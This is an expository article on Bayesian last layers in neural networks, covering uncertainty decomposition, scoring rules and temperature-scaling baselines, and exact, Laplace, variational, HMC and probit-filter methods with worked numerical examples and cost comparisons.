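# Bayesian last layers in neural networks: whether they improve accuracy and calibration

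## What a Bayesian last layer is and how its predictions are scored

A Bayesian last layer, also called a stochastic last layer, is a final neural network layer whose weights have a probability distribution, while every other weight in the network keeps one fixed value. The aim is to get more reliable uncertainty estimates with little extra computation, and some researchers also report better accuracy. The apparent size of the gain depends heavily on what they compare the method with and how they score the predictions.

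### Features, weights and two kinds of uncertainty

Most neural networks used for prediction have two parts. The backbone holds nearly all the weights and turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features. The last layer is a linear map that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. In regression, where the target is a quantity such as a price, that sum is the prediction. In classification, the last layer has a separate set of weights for each class and produces one sum per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

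Ordinary training chooses a single value for every weight, a point estimate, and the result is a deterministic network. Many other settings would usually have fitted the training data about as well, and they would not all agree about a new input. The Bayesian approach keeps them in play. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that holds before any data come in (usually a bell-shaped Gaussian). Updating the prior on the training data yields the posterior, which gives most of its probability to settings that explain the data well. To predict, one averages over the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write this average, the posterior predictive, as

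p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

where x is the new input, y the outcome, D the training data and w the weights. If two settings of the weights were equally probable, and one gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the posterior predictive would be 0.7. In a Bayesian last layer, w covers the last-layer weights alone.

Regression makes the effect easy to see. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, write the target as y = wᵀφ(x) + ε, where φ(x) is the vector of features and ε is random noise with variance σ². When the posterior over w is a Gaussian with covariance matrix V, the prediction is a Gaussian too, and its variance is

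σ² + φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x)

The σ² term is the variance of the noise in the data. The other term comes from uncertainty about the weights and varies with the input. For example, a network might have a single feature, a noise variance of 1 and a posterior variance of 0.25 for its one weight. Where the feature equals 1, the predictive variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Where it equals 4, the predictive variance is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. A deterministic network with the same noise variance would give 1 for both inputs.

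The literature calls the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the doubt about the weights epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduce the epistemic part but not the noise. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors all finding a case too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic uncertainty to each doctor giving a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others. A 50:50 forecast can come from either situation. The split also depends on which inputs the model has. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting from price and floor area alone whether a house will sell within a month, where much of what looks like noise disappears once the model also has the location. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention. Because a Bayesian last layer treats the features as fixed, its epistemic term leaves out any doubt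 about whether the backbone learned the right ones.

### Why stop at the last layer

The reason is mostly computational. An exact posterior over all the weights is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, and the approximations need a lot of compute. One standard method, Bayes by Backprop, doubles the number of trainable parameters and averages predictions over repeated draws of the weights.

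Bayesian inference is easier in the last layer because that layer is linear. Once the backbone is fixed, a regression network with Gaussian noise becomes Bayesian linear regression on the features, which has an exact solution. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, state that this takes on the order of N + M³ operations for N training examples and M features. A Gaussian process, the classical Bayesian method for regression, takes on the order of N³. With 10,000 examples and 50 features, N + M³ is 135,000 and N³ is a trillion. In classification, the softmax prevents an exact solution, and researchers have proposed several approximations.

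Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, credited earlier versions of the Bayesian last layer to Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2008), Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal (2010) and Calandra and colleagues (2014). They trained a network in the ordinary way and then replaced its output layer with a Bayesian linear regression. They used it for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings of a system that takes a lot of time or money to test, using a model to predict which untried settings look promising. Other groups applied the method to reinforcement learning and active learning (choosing which data to collect next), often under the name "neural linear model". Ober and Rasmussen found no systematic test of it on plain regression before their own.

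In those applications, the uncertainty guides the choice of the next experiment. Harrison and colleagues later made a broader claim, that their variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) improves accuracy, likelihood and calibration in both regression and classification while adding little computation to a standard network. Marković, Heins and colleagues fitted Bayesian last layers on top of DINOv3, a family of large pretrained image backbones, in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (October 2026). Fitting a distribution over every weight takes too much computation at that scale, so limiting the distribution to the last layer is the practical compromise.

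### Five scores

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct, so 80 correct out of 100 is 80%. For regression, the equivalent is the root mean squared error (RMSE). If a network predicts 2, 5 and 9 and the true values are 3, 5 and 7, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, the mean of their squares is 1.67, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 1.29. Neither score measures how confident the network was.

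The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes into account a model's stated uncertainty as well as its accuracy. It is the average, over the test cases, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 for the true class contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61. The average is 1.80, mostly because of the one confident mistake. In regression, the probability density is used instead. If a Gaussian prediction misses by 2, the NLL is 2.92 with a stated standard deviation of 1 and 2.11 with a standard deviation of 2, while the RMSE is the same in both cases. Many papers report the test log-likelihood, which is the NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

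The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three classes scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.34 if the third is. The score cannot exceed 2, so it penalizes confident mistakes less severely than the NLL, which has no upper limit. Some papers divide the sum by the number of classes, which would turn 0.14 into 0.047, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

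A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The paper measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 51 (85%) are right, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

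### Temperature scaling, the baseline to beat

Guo and colleagues found that the image and text classifiers of 2017 were usually miscalibrated, with an ECE typically between 4 and 10%. They also found that temperature scaling, which takes very little compute, was an effective remedy. It divides all the class scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards uniform, and one below 1 sharpens them. One picks T after training by minimising the NLL on validation data. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, and from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

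Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a positive number. This never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the top class. They also show that fitting the temperature is a convex problem with a single solution, provided the classifier makes at least one mistake on the validation data. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which makes the scaled network completely certain of every prediction. This is dangerous when the classifier made no mistakes only because the validation set was small. Mattei and Loureiro's simplest remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

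Averaging over a posterior tends to soften a classifier's probabilities, so a Bayesian method can beat a network without temperature scaling simply by correcting the temperature. The classifiers below are invented examples for a problem with two equally common classes, and their Brier scores sum over both classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50:50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
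| Always 85% confident, right 85 times in 100 | 85% | 0 | 0.423 | 0.255 |
| Always 99% confident, right 90 times in 100 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| The 99% classifier after temperature scaling (T ≈ 2.1) | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 |

Suppose the 85% classifier were a Bayesian network and the 99% classifier a deterministic one. On the raw outputs, the Bayesian network would have better ECE and NLL, and a paper could report that it improves uncertainty estimates with a modest loss of accuracy. After fitting one number, the deterministic network would have the better NLL and the two would have the same ECE.

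Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, compared Bayesian and ensemble methods on image classification and found that the ranking by log-likelihood could change with the temperature. With every method at its best temperature, ordinary networks matched several Bayesian ones in most cases on three architectures. Those Bayesian methods put randomness throughout the network, so the result doesn't show how Bayesian last layers would compare, but they too should be compared with a temperature-scaled baseline. Ashukha and colleagues call temperature scaling "a must for a fair evaluation" and apply it to the Bayesian methods too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of calibration across model families, likewise found that temperature scaling removes a main confounder when comparing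 models. Marković and colleagues give their deterministic baseline temperature scaling and the same tuning protocol as their own method.

A Bayesian last layer could help where the baseline, temperature scaling, falls short. A single temperature makes the network more or less confident on all inputs at once. Heiss and colleagues point out that a network may be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, which no single temperature can fix. Marković and colleagues add that temperature scaling needs a separate validation split and is applied after training, so it cannot improve the features or keep the network calibrated while they are still changing.

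### How the scores come apart

The predictions in the first row of the table are useless despite their perfect ECE. Ashukha and colleagues note that constant, uniform predictions also minimise the ECE for real classifiers, so it isn't sensible to optimise the ECE directly or interpret it without the accuracy.

Binning also introduces errors into the ECE. For example, a bin might hold 50 predictions at confidence 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 at confidence 0.89, of which 40 are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, but splitting it at 0.85 would give two bins with gaps of 9 points each. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation as one source of error in binned estimates and sampling as another. If a bin holds ten predictions at confidence 0.85, the closest possible accuracies are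 80% and 90%, so the gap is at least 5 points even for a perfectly calibrated network. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that the error of the estimate depends strongly on the number of bins. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of the ECE can be reliable at finite sample sizes without assumptions about the data. A difference of half a percentage point in ECE between two methods, with one choice of bins and a few thousand test images, is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

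NLL has a different defect, because it combines two kinds of error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split it into calibration error, which correcting the probabilities after training could remove, and refinement error, which reflects how well the classifier separates the classes. They estimate refinement error as the loss that remains after temperature scaling. In the table, the 99% classifier has an NLL of 0.470, of which 0.325 is refinement error and 0.145 is calibration error. Ashukha and colleagues found that the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 across the models they tested, and above 0.95 once each model had its best temperature. A classifier with a lower NLL after scaling is therefore probably more accurate. During training, however, Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error on CIFAR-100 fall from 29% to 27%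 while its test NLL got worse.

A Bayesian method can get a higher test log-likelihood from a less accurate posterior. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) constructed examples of this. In one, they generated 100 points whose noise grew with x and fitted a straight line that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, which is clear evidence of a positive relationship. They then gradually increased the variance of a close approximation to that posterior, and the test log-likelihood rose because wider predictions covered more of the scattered data. The version with the highest score had an interval for the slope from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so an analyst who trusted the score would have missed the relationship.

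The effect also occurs without deliberate inflation. Deshpande and colleagues used five learning rates to run SWAG, a standard method that fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser visits around the best fit. The rate with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation of the posterior. Even with a correctly specified model and ten data points, some approximations that were too wide scored higher than the exact posterior. Test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data, and the exact posterior may not give the closest predictions when data are limited or the model is wrong.

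Test log-likelihood can also disagree with RMSE. In another of their experiments, the data lay around a straight line with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise, while the other had the right noise but a line forced 0.45 too high at the origin. After 100,000 training points, the model with the misplaced line had the better test log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but the worse RMSE (1.025 against 1.000). That RMSE gap is small, but it was large between two Gaussian processes, where the fit with an RMSE of 0.355 had a lower test log-likelihood than one with an RMSE of 0.737 because its noise variance was set far too high.

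Deshpande and colleagues still consider test log-likelihood a compelling measure when prediction is the goal, and they ask researchers to say what their goal is. For regression, their examples suggest comparing a Bayesian last layer with a deterministic network whose noise variance has been refit on validation data. The Bayesian last layer's extra variance term widens every prediction. If the deterministic network's noise variance was too small, almost any widening will raise the test log-likelihood, however good or bad the posterior is. Refitting the noise variance does for regression roughly what temperature scaling does for classification.

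The choice of data also matters. Berta and colleagues report that large models trained in a single pass over huge datasets are often well calibrated, but tend to lose this calibration when they are fine-tuned for a specific task. A Bayesian last layer may therefore have little to correct before fine-tuning and much more afterwards. A temperature fitted on inputs like the training data may not suit data from a different source. To be testable, the claim that Bayesian last layers improve calibration needs to specify the baseline, the score and the data.

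## Ways of computing the distribution over the last layer

The results also depend on the algorithm, because "Bayesian last layer" covers several ways of computing a distribution over the last layer's weights. Some use the exact solution available for regression, and others approximate the posterior. The methods also differ in whether they keep a trained backbone fixed or train it together with the distribution.

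### Exact regression

Let F be the matrix with one row of features for each training example, Y the column of targets, σ² the noise variance and α the prior variance of each weight, with a prior mean of zero. Ober and Rasmussen give the posterior as a Gaussian with covariance matrix V and mean m, where

V⁻¹ = I/α + FᵀF/σ²

m = V FᵀY/σ²

and I is the identity matrix. The inverse covariance V⁻¹, or precision, is a sum of a part from the prior and a part from the data, so more data can only make the posterior narrower. The targets Y enter the mean but not the covariance. For a given noise variance, the width of the posterior therefore depends only on where the training examples lie in feature space. For a new input x, the prediction has mean mᵀφ(x) and the familiar variance σ² + φ(x)ᵀVφ(x).

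Suppose a network has a single last-layer feature, a prior variance of 1 on its weight and a noise variance of 0.25. It has four training observations, all at feature value 1, with targets that average 1. The posterior precision of the weight is 1 + 4/0.25 = 17, so its posterior variance is 1/17. Its posterior mean is 16/17, slightly below the observed average because the prior pulls it towards zero. At feature value 3, the prediction has mean 2.82 and variance 0.25 + 9/17 = 0.779. A plug-in prediction, which treats the posterior mean weight as certain, has the same mean but a variance of 0.25.

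| Prediction at feature value 3 | Variance | NLL if it misses by 1.5 | NLL if it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.779 | 2.24 | 0.79 |
| Plug-in | 0.25 | 4.73 | 0.23 |

The wider prediction scores better only when the error exceeds about 0.65. Over many test points, it has the lower average NLL if the mean squared error exceeds about 0.42, so widening helps only if errors far from the training data are larger than the noise variance implies.

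The gap between the two predictions shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With 400 observations at feature value 1 instead of four, the predictive variance at 3 would be 0.256. The gap stays large only in directions that the training features do not cover. If the network had a second feature that was zero in every training example, the weight on that feature would keep its prior variance of 1, and an input where that feature was 3 would have an extra predictive variance of 9.

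### Training the features on the marginal likelihood

These formulas take the features, the noise variance and the prior variance as given. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) lists maximum likelihood, MAP estimation and maximising the marginal likelihood as the three accepted ways to learn the features. MAP estimation, which Snoek and colleagues used, is the most common. It amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Ober and Rasmussen then sample the two variances in proportion to the marginal likelihood. They point out that ordinary training does not favour features that are useful for expressing uncertainty away from the data.

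The alternative is to choose the backbone weights so that the marginal likelihood is as high as possible. With N examples and M features, its negative logarithm is

(N/2) log 2πσ² + ½ log det(αV⁻¹) + ‖Y − Fm‖²/(2σ²) + ‖m‖²/(2α)

The last two terms measure the misfit and the size of the weights. The determinant term compares the width of the prior with that of the posterior, so it penalizes flexibility that the data had to rule out. In the example it equals ½ ln 17 = 1.42. Raising the prior variance to 100 would barely move the posterior mean, from 0.94 to 1.00, but it would increase the determinant term to 3.69 and lower the log marginal likelihood by 1.81. One can therefore use the marginal likelihood to choose a prior variance, or a set of features, without validation data.

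Each training step computes the features of every training example, forms V⁻¹, solves for m, evaluates the expression and backpropagates its gradient into the backbone. The determinant is not a sum over examples, so the small random batches used in ordinary training give biased estimates of the gradient. The exact calculation also differentiates through a matrix inverse, because m depends on V. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, removed the explicit inverse by treating m as a free variable and optimising it together with the backbone. They proved that this leaves the optimum unchanged, because for any given features the expression is lowest when m is the posterior mean. The determinant still depends on the whole training set.

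A flexible backbone can also overfit this objective by driving the noise variance towards zero. Ober and Rasmussen tried weight decay on the backbone and a prior on the noise variance that keeps the posterior exact. With that prior, the prediction is a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

### The Laplace approximation after training

For classification, the Laplace approximation replaces the intractable posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Laplace Redux* and provide a software library that treats only the last layer as uncertain by default. The training loss, including weight decay, equals minus the log posterior up to a constant. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the loss nearby is approximately quadratic, which corresponds to a Gaussian posterior. The covariance is the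 inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the narrower the Gaussian, because fewer settings of the weights fit almost equally well. In regression with a known noise variance, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the approximation returns the exact posterior.

With two classes and one class score, each training example adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to the precision, where φ is its feature vector and p is the network's probability for the first class. Suppose a classifier has one feature and a prior variance of 1, and is trained on 15 examples with feature value 1, 12 of them from the first class. The MAP weight is 1.01, which gives p = 0.73. The precision is 1 + 15 × 0.196 = 3.94, so the variance is 0.254. At feature value 3, the plug-in probability is 95.4%. The class score there has mean 3.03 and variance 2.29, and averaging the predicted probability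 over this distribution gives about 90%.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an example to which the network assigns a probability of 0.5, and 0.0099 for one that it classifies with 99% confidence. A network that fits nearly all its training data with high confidence therefore has a very flat loss in the last layer, and the prior variance largely determines the width of the posterior. Daxberger and colleagues describe tuning this variance on validation data, sometimes with additional out-of-distribution data, or by maximising a Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which needs no validation data.

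With K classes and M features, the covariance matrix of the last layer's weights has KM rows and KM columns, as *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) sets out. For 1,000 classes and 1,280 features, that is 1.6 trillion entries, which take up 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual remedy is a Kronecker factorisation, which writes the covariance between two weights as the product of one number for their pair of features and another for their pair of classes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) applies it to the last layer alone. Memory falls from K²M² to K² + M², according to *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), or 2.6 million numbers here. The number of operations needed for inversion falls from the order of K³M³ to K³ + M³, as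 *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) notes. The factorised covariance is less accurate because the method sums the feature part and the class part over the training examples separately, although each example has its own pairing of the two. A simpler version, which needs even less memory and computation, keeps only a variance for each weight.

### From uncertain class scores to probabilities

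Because the last layer is linear, a Gaussian over its weights gives a Gaussian over the class scores of any input. Turning this distribution into class probabilities takes another approximation. The simplest method is to draw many sets of scores, apply the softmax to each and average the results.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, explain why the average has no formula. An exponentiated score with mean μ and variance s² has the average exp(μ + s²/2), but the softmax divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which is also random. One can approximate the average of the ratio by the ratio of the averages, which is exact when the sum does not vary. With the softmax, however, this approximation can lose the effect of the variance. If every class score has the same variance, the factor exp(s²/2) cancels and the result is the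 plug-in prediction.

Mucsányi and colleagues apply the same step to networks that use another function in place of the exponential. One choice is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The probability of class k is then approximately

Φ(μₖ/√(1 + sₖ²)) / Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/√(1 + sⱼ²))

Here a larger variance pulls a score towards zero, so uncertainty does soften the prediction. The binary example above used the equivalent formula for the sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax, which divides the score by √(1 + πs²/8). This divisor is 1.38 at feature value 3, so the averaging acts like a temperature of 1.38 there. At feature value 1 the scores vary less, so the temperature is closer to 1.

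### Variational Bayesian last layers

Variational inference approximates the posterior by searching a family of simple distributions for the one that maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is the average log-likelihood of the data under the chosen distribution, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from the prior. In VBLL, Harrison and colleagues choose a Gaussian whose mean m and covariance V are now trainable parameters, and compute the bound without sampling.

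For regression, each training example with features φ and target y contributes

log N(y | mᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀVφ/(2σ²)

where N(y | mᵀφ, σ²) is the density of a Gaussian with mean mᵀφ and variance σ². The correction term arises because the squared error of a random weight vector is, on average, the squared error of its mean plus φᵀVφ. The full objective averages these contributions over the N examples and subtracts the KL divergence divided by N. Since both parts are now sums or constants, a small random batch gives an unbiased gradient, and the method can train like an ordinary network.

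The regression bound is tight, meaning it equals the log marginal likelihood when the chosen Gaussian is the exact posterior. Optimising the bound for given features therefore gives the formulas for exact regression. If all four observations in the earlier example were 1, the log marginal likelihood would be −2.79. The bound would also be −2.79 at the exact posterior, which has mean 16/17 and variance 1/17, but would fall to −2.94 if the variance doubled to 2/17.

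For classification, Harrison and colleagues give each class its own Gaussian, with mean mₖ and covariance Vₖ, and drop the covariances between classes. The log probability of the true class is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Averaging the score is easy, but the average of the log-sum has no formula. The method replaces it with the logarithm of the average sum, which does have one. An example whose true class is y contributes

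mᵧᵀφ − log Σₖ exp(mₖᵀφ + ½(φᵀVₖφ + σₖ²))

where σₖ² is an optional noise variance for the score of class k.

This bound is not tight because the derivation uses Jensen's inequality twice, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The first use gives the ordinary variational bound, which is exact if the chosen distribution equals the posterior. The second use, on the log-sum, leaves a gap whenever the sum of the exponentiated scores varies, even under the exact posterior. For example, take two classes whose scores both have mean 0 and variance 1, with no extra noise. The true average log probability of either class is −0.90, while the bound gives −ln 2 − ½ = −1.19. With no variance, both would be −0.69. The variance therefore lowers the bound by 0.50 but the true average by only 0.21, so the bound favours narrower posteriors than the ordinary variational bound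 does. Harrison and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for an objective free of sampling noise. They mention that tighter bounds exist and say they chose this one for simplicity.

A generative version of the Bayesian last layer models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution with an uncertain mean, and assigns an input to the class it most probably came from. It predicts without sampling, whereas the standard classification version needs samples or a further approximation at test time.

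### Sampling the weights

Sampling methods avoid the assumption that the posterior is Gaussian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its slide over the surface for a fixed number of small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal to correct for numerical error in the simulation. Repeating this many times produces samples from the true posterior, and the model averages its predictions over them. HMC uses the slope of the surface, so it can cross the posterior in fewer moves than sampling methods that move at random.

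HMC needs a gradient over the training data at every step, which makes it impractical for a whole modern network. For the last layer alone, the backbone runs once per training example and all later steps reuse the stored features. Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, used this approach to predict whether chemical compounds act on a given protein. They trained a small network, removed its last layer and sampled the weights of a Bayesian logistic regression in its place. They used a burn-in of 500 samples, which are discarded, and 1,000 samples, with 1,200 steps of size 0.01 for each. That is at least 1.2 million gradient evaluations, which is practical only because the model is a logistic regression on a few thousand compounds. To make sampling more efficient, they scaled the sampler's motion with the Hessian at the MAP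 estimate, which the Laplace approximation also uses. HMC samples from the true posterior, but the width of that posterior still depends on a constant in the prior, which they tuned on validation data.

### A filter with closed-form updates

Marković and colleagues change the likelihood so that classification becomes almost as easy as regression. They replace the softmax with K separate yes-or-no questions, one per class, and give "yes" the probability Φ(wₖᵀx), where x is the feature vector with a 1 appended for the bias. This surrogate allows several classes to be true at once, or none, so it becomes a proper classifier only after conditioning on exactly one "yes". The surrogate always gives the observed label a lower probability than this classifier does, so any lower bound for the surrogate also holds for the classifier.

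The yes-or-no model has an equivalent form with a hidden score for each example and class, equal to wₖᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The answer is "yes" when the hidden score is positive. If one knew the hidden scores, fitting the weights would be linear regression with a noise variance of 1. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the expected hidden score of each example and class, given the current mean weights and the label. If the current score is a, this is a + n(a)/Φ(a) for the true class and a − n(a)/Φ(−a) for every other class, where n is the standard normal density.
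2. It updates the mean weights by linear regression on those expected scores.

If the current score is 2, the expected hidden score is 2.06 when the class is the true one and −0.37 when it is not. Examples that the model already gets right therefore have almost no effect, while mistakes have a large one. The alternation is slow to adjust the overall scale of the scores, so Marković and colleagues add a rescaling to each round, which reaches the same solution in fewer rounds.

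Each batch adds XᵀX to the precision, where X holds the batch's feature vectors. As in exact regression, this term does not depend on the labels. It is also the same for every class, so all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. A confidently classified example therefore narrows the posterior as much as an ambiguous one, whereas under the Laplace approximation the confident example has much less effect. The shared matrix also cannot represent greater uncertainty about a rare class, and Marković and colleagues list severe class imbalance as a possible weakness.

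The algorithm processes the data in batches, using the posterior after each batch as the prior for the next. Before each new batch, it adds a small amount q, called the process noise, to the variance of every weight. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, does the same to allow for movement between measurements. Here, the added variance allows for changes in the best last-layer weights when the backbone is also training.

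Process noise also keeps the variance from shrinking to zero, even when the backbone is frozen. Consider one direction in feature space where each batch adds a precision of λ. Without process noise, a variance that starts at 1 falls to 1/(1 + mλ) after m batches, so predictions approach plug-in predictions, however unfamiliar the input. If process noise adds q to the variance at each batch, the variance settles where this balances the reduction from the data, at about √(q/λ) when λq is small. If λ is 100 and q is one millionth, the variance settles at about 0.0001. Without process noise, it would fall to about 0.0000003 after the 30,000 steps that Marković and colleagues allowed for training on frozen features. The filter's memory also depends on q and is about 1/√(λq) batches, which is 100 here.

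The filter's covariance is not the posterior for a fixed dataset, because the algorithm passes over the same training data repeatedly without resetting. It therefore counts each example many times, and the process noise offsets the resulting false certainty. Marković and colleagues choose q by searching for the value that minimises NLL on validation data, so the spread of the weights is partly tuned, as a temperature is.

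Prediction uses the identity behind the formula of Mucsányi and colleagues. Averaged over the weights, the probability of "yes" for class k is Φ(mₖᵀx/s(x)), with

s(x) = √(1 + q‖x‖² + xᵀΣx)

Since s(x) is one positive number shared by all classes, it acts as a temperature that varies with the input. It is larger for inputs whose features lie in directions that the training features cover poorly. A constant s(x) would be ordinary temperature scaling. To get class probabilities, the method divides each class's odds of "yes" by the sum of the odds over all classes. This only approximates the average over the posterior, and that average has no exact formula here either.

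### Fitting after training or together with the features

Last-layer Laplace, last-layer HMC and exact regression on MAP features can all be applied to an already trained network, including a downloaded one, without changing the backbone. Laplace uses the trained last-layer weights as its mean, so any fault in them carries over. Training on the marginal likelihood instead learns the features and the posterior together. VBLL and the probit filter can be used during or after training. Harrison and colleagues describe a post-training version of VBLL that freezes the backbone, starts from the trained last layer and optimises the same bound.

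In joint training, the uncertainty affects what the backbone learns. The VBLL regression objective contains the term φᵀVφ/(2σ²), whose gradient pushes the backbone towards features for which the posterior variance is small relative to the noise. Joint training can also be less stable. Harrison and colleagues had to limit the gradients late in training, especially in regression, where small changes in the features have large effects once the noise variance is low. For the probit filter, the backbone receives the gradient of the classification loss, while the last layer updates in closed form, without a learning rate.

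A jointly trained Bayesian last layer differs from a deterministic network in its features, its mean weights and its averaging over the weight distribution, so a gain in accuracy could come from any of the three. In the probit filter, averaging cannot change the predicted class because it divides every class score by the same number. Marković and colleagues therefore attribute the accuracy differences on frozen features to the mean weights. For VBLL and Laplace, one can isolate the effect of averaging by predicting from the same trained network twice, once with the full distribution and once with only its mean.

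### Cost in feature width and number of classes

In the table, N is the number of training examples, M features, K classes, B examples per batch and R rounds of the filter's alternation. The last column assumes 1,280 features and 1,000 classes, and counts every entry of a matrix, although only about half the entries of a symmetric matrix need to be stored.

| Method | Order of the work to fit it | Extra numbers stored | With 1,280 features and 1,000 classes |
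|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regression, one output | NM² + M³, once or at every step on the marginal likelihood | M² | 1.6 million |
| Laplace, full covariance | N K²M² + K³M³, once | K²M² | 1.6 trillion |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | N(K² + M²) + K³ + M³, once | K² + M² | 2.6 million |
| VBLL, full covariance per class | KM² per example, every pass | KM² | 1.6 billion |
| VBLL, one variance per weight | KM per example, every pass | KM | 1.3 million |
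| HMC, 1,000 samples | NKM per gradient step | 1,000 KM | 1.3 billion |
| Probit filter | M³ + BM² + R(BKM + KM²) per batch | M² | 1.6 million |

The first row includes the M² operations per example needed to form FᵀF, which Ober and Rasmussen leave out of their N + M³ figure.

In a timing test by Harrison and colleagues on ten classes, VBLL made each training step 5.2% longer, or 13.4% longer in the generative version. With 1,280 features, full covariances have 16 million entries for ten classes and 1.6 billion for 1,000 classes, which is more than the number of parameters in most image backbones. The version with one variance per weight adds little overhead at any size, but it ignores all correlations between features. Marković and colleagues used that version in their comparisons.

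Their filter keeps the correlations between features, and its storage does not grow with the number of classes. It stores 0.82 million distinct entries for the largest DINOv3 backbone they used. With the same backbone, VBLL with one variance per weight needs 1.28 million numbers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but only 0.25 million for the 196 classes of Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs. All of these take at most a few megabytes, so memory is not a reason to prefer either method at this scale. The filter's M³ term is also modest, at about two billion operations for a feature width M of 1,280, but it grows eightfold each time the width doubles.

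Mucsányi and colleagues point out that, at prediction time, the time and memory needed to sample class scores at a given precision grow in proportion to the number of classes. In a naive implementation of last-layer Laplace, the computation per input grows with the cube of the number of classes, according to *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023). That paper reduces the computation per input by drawing the random numbers and doing most of the matrix multiplication before any test input arrives. Marković and colleagues drew 200 samples per prediction for VBLL on frozen features and 20 when fine-tuning the whole network, while their own filter needed no samples.

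## What theory says averaging over the last layer should gain

Averaging over the last layer's weights changes a prediction only where the posterior leaves the class scores uncertain. Theorists have studied the effect on inputs very far from the training data, on test inputs that vary in familiarity, and on ordinary test inputs as the training set grows. The strongest guarantee is for inputs very far from the training data, which matter least for accuracy and calibration on a normal test set.

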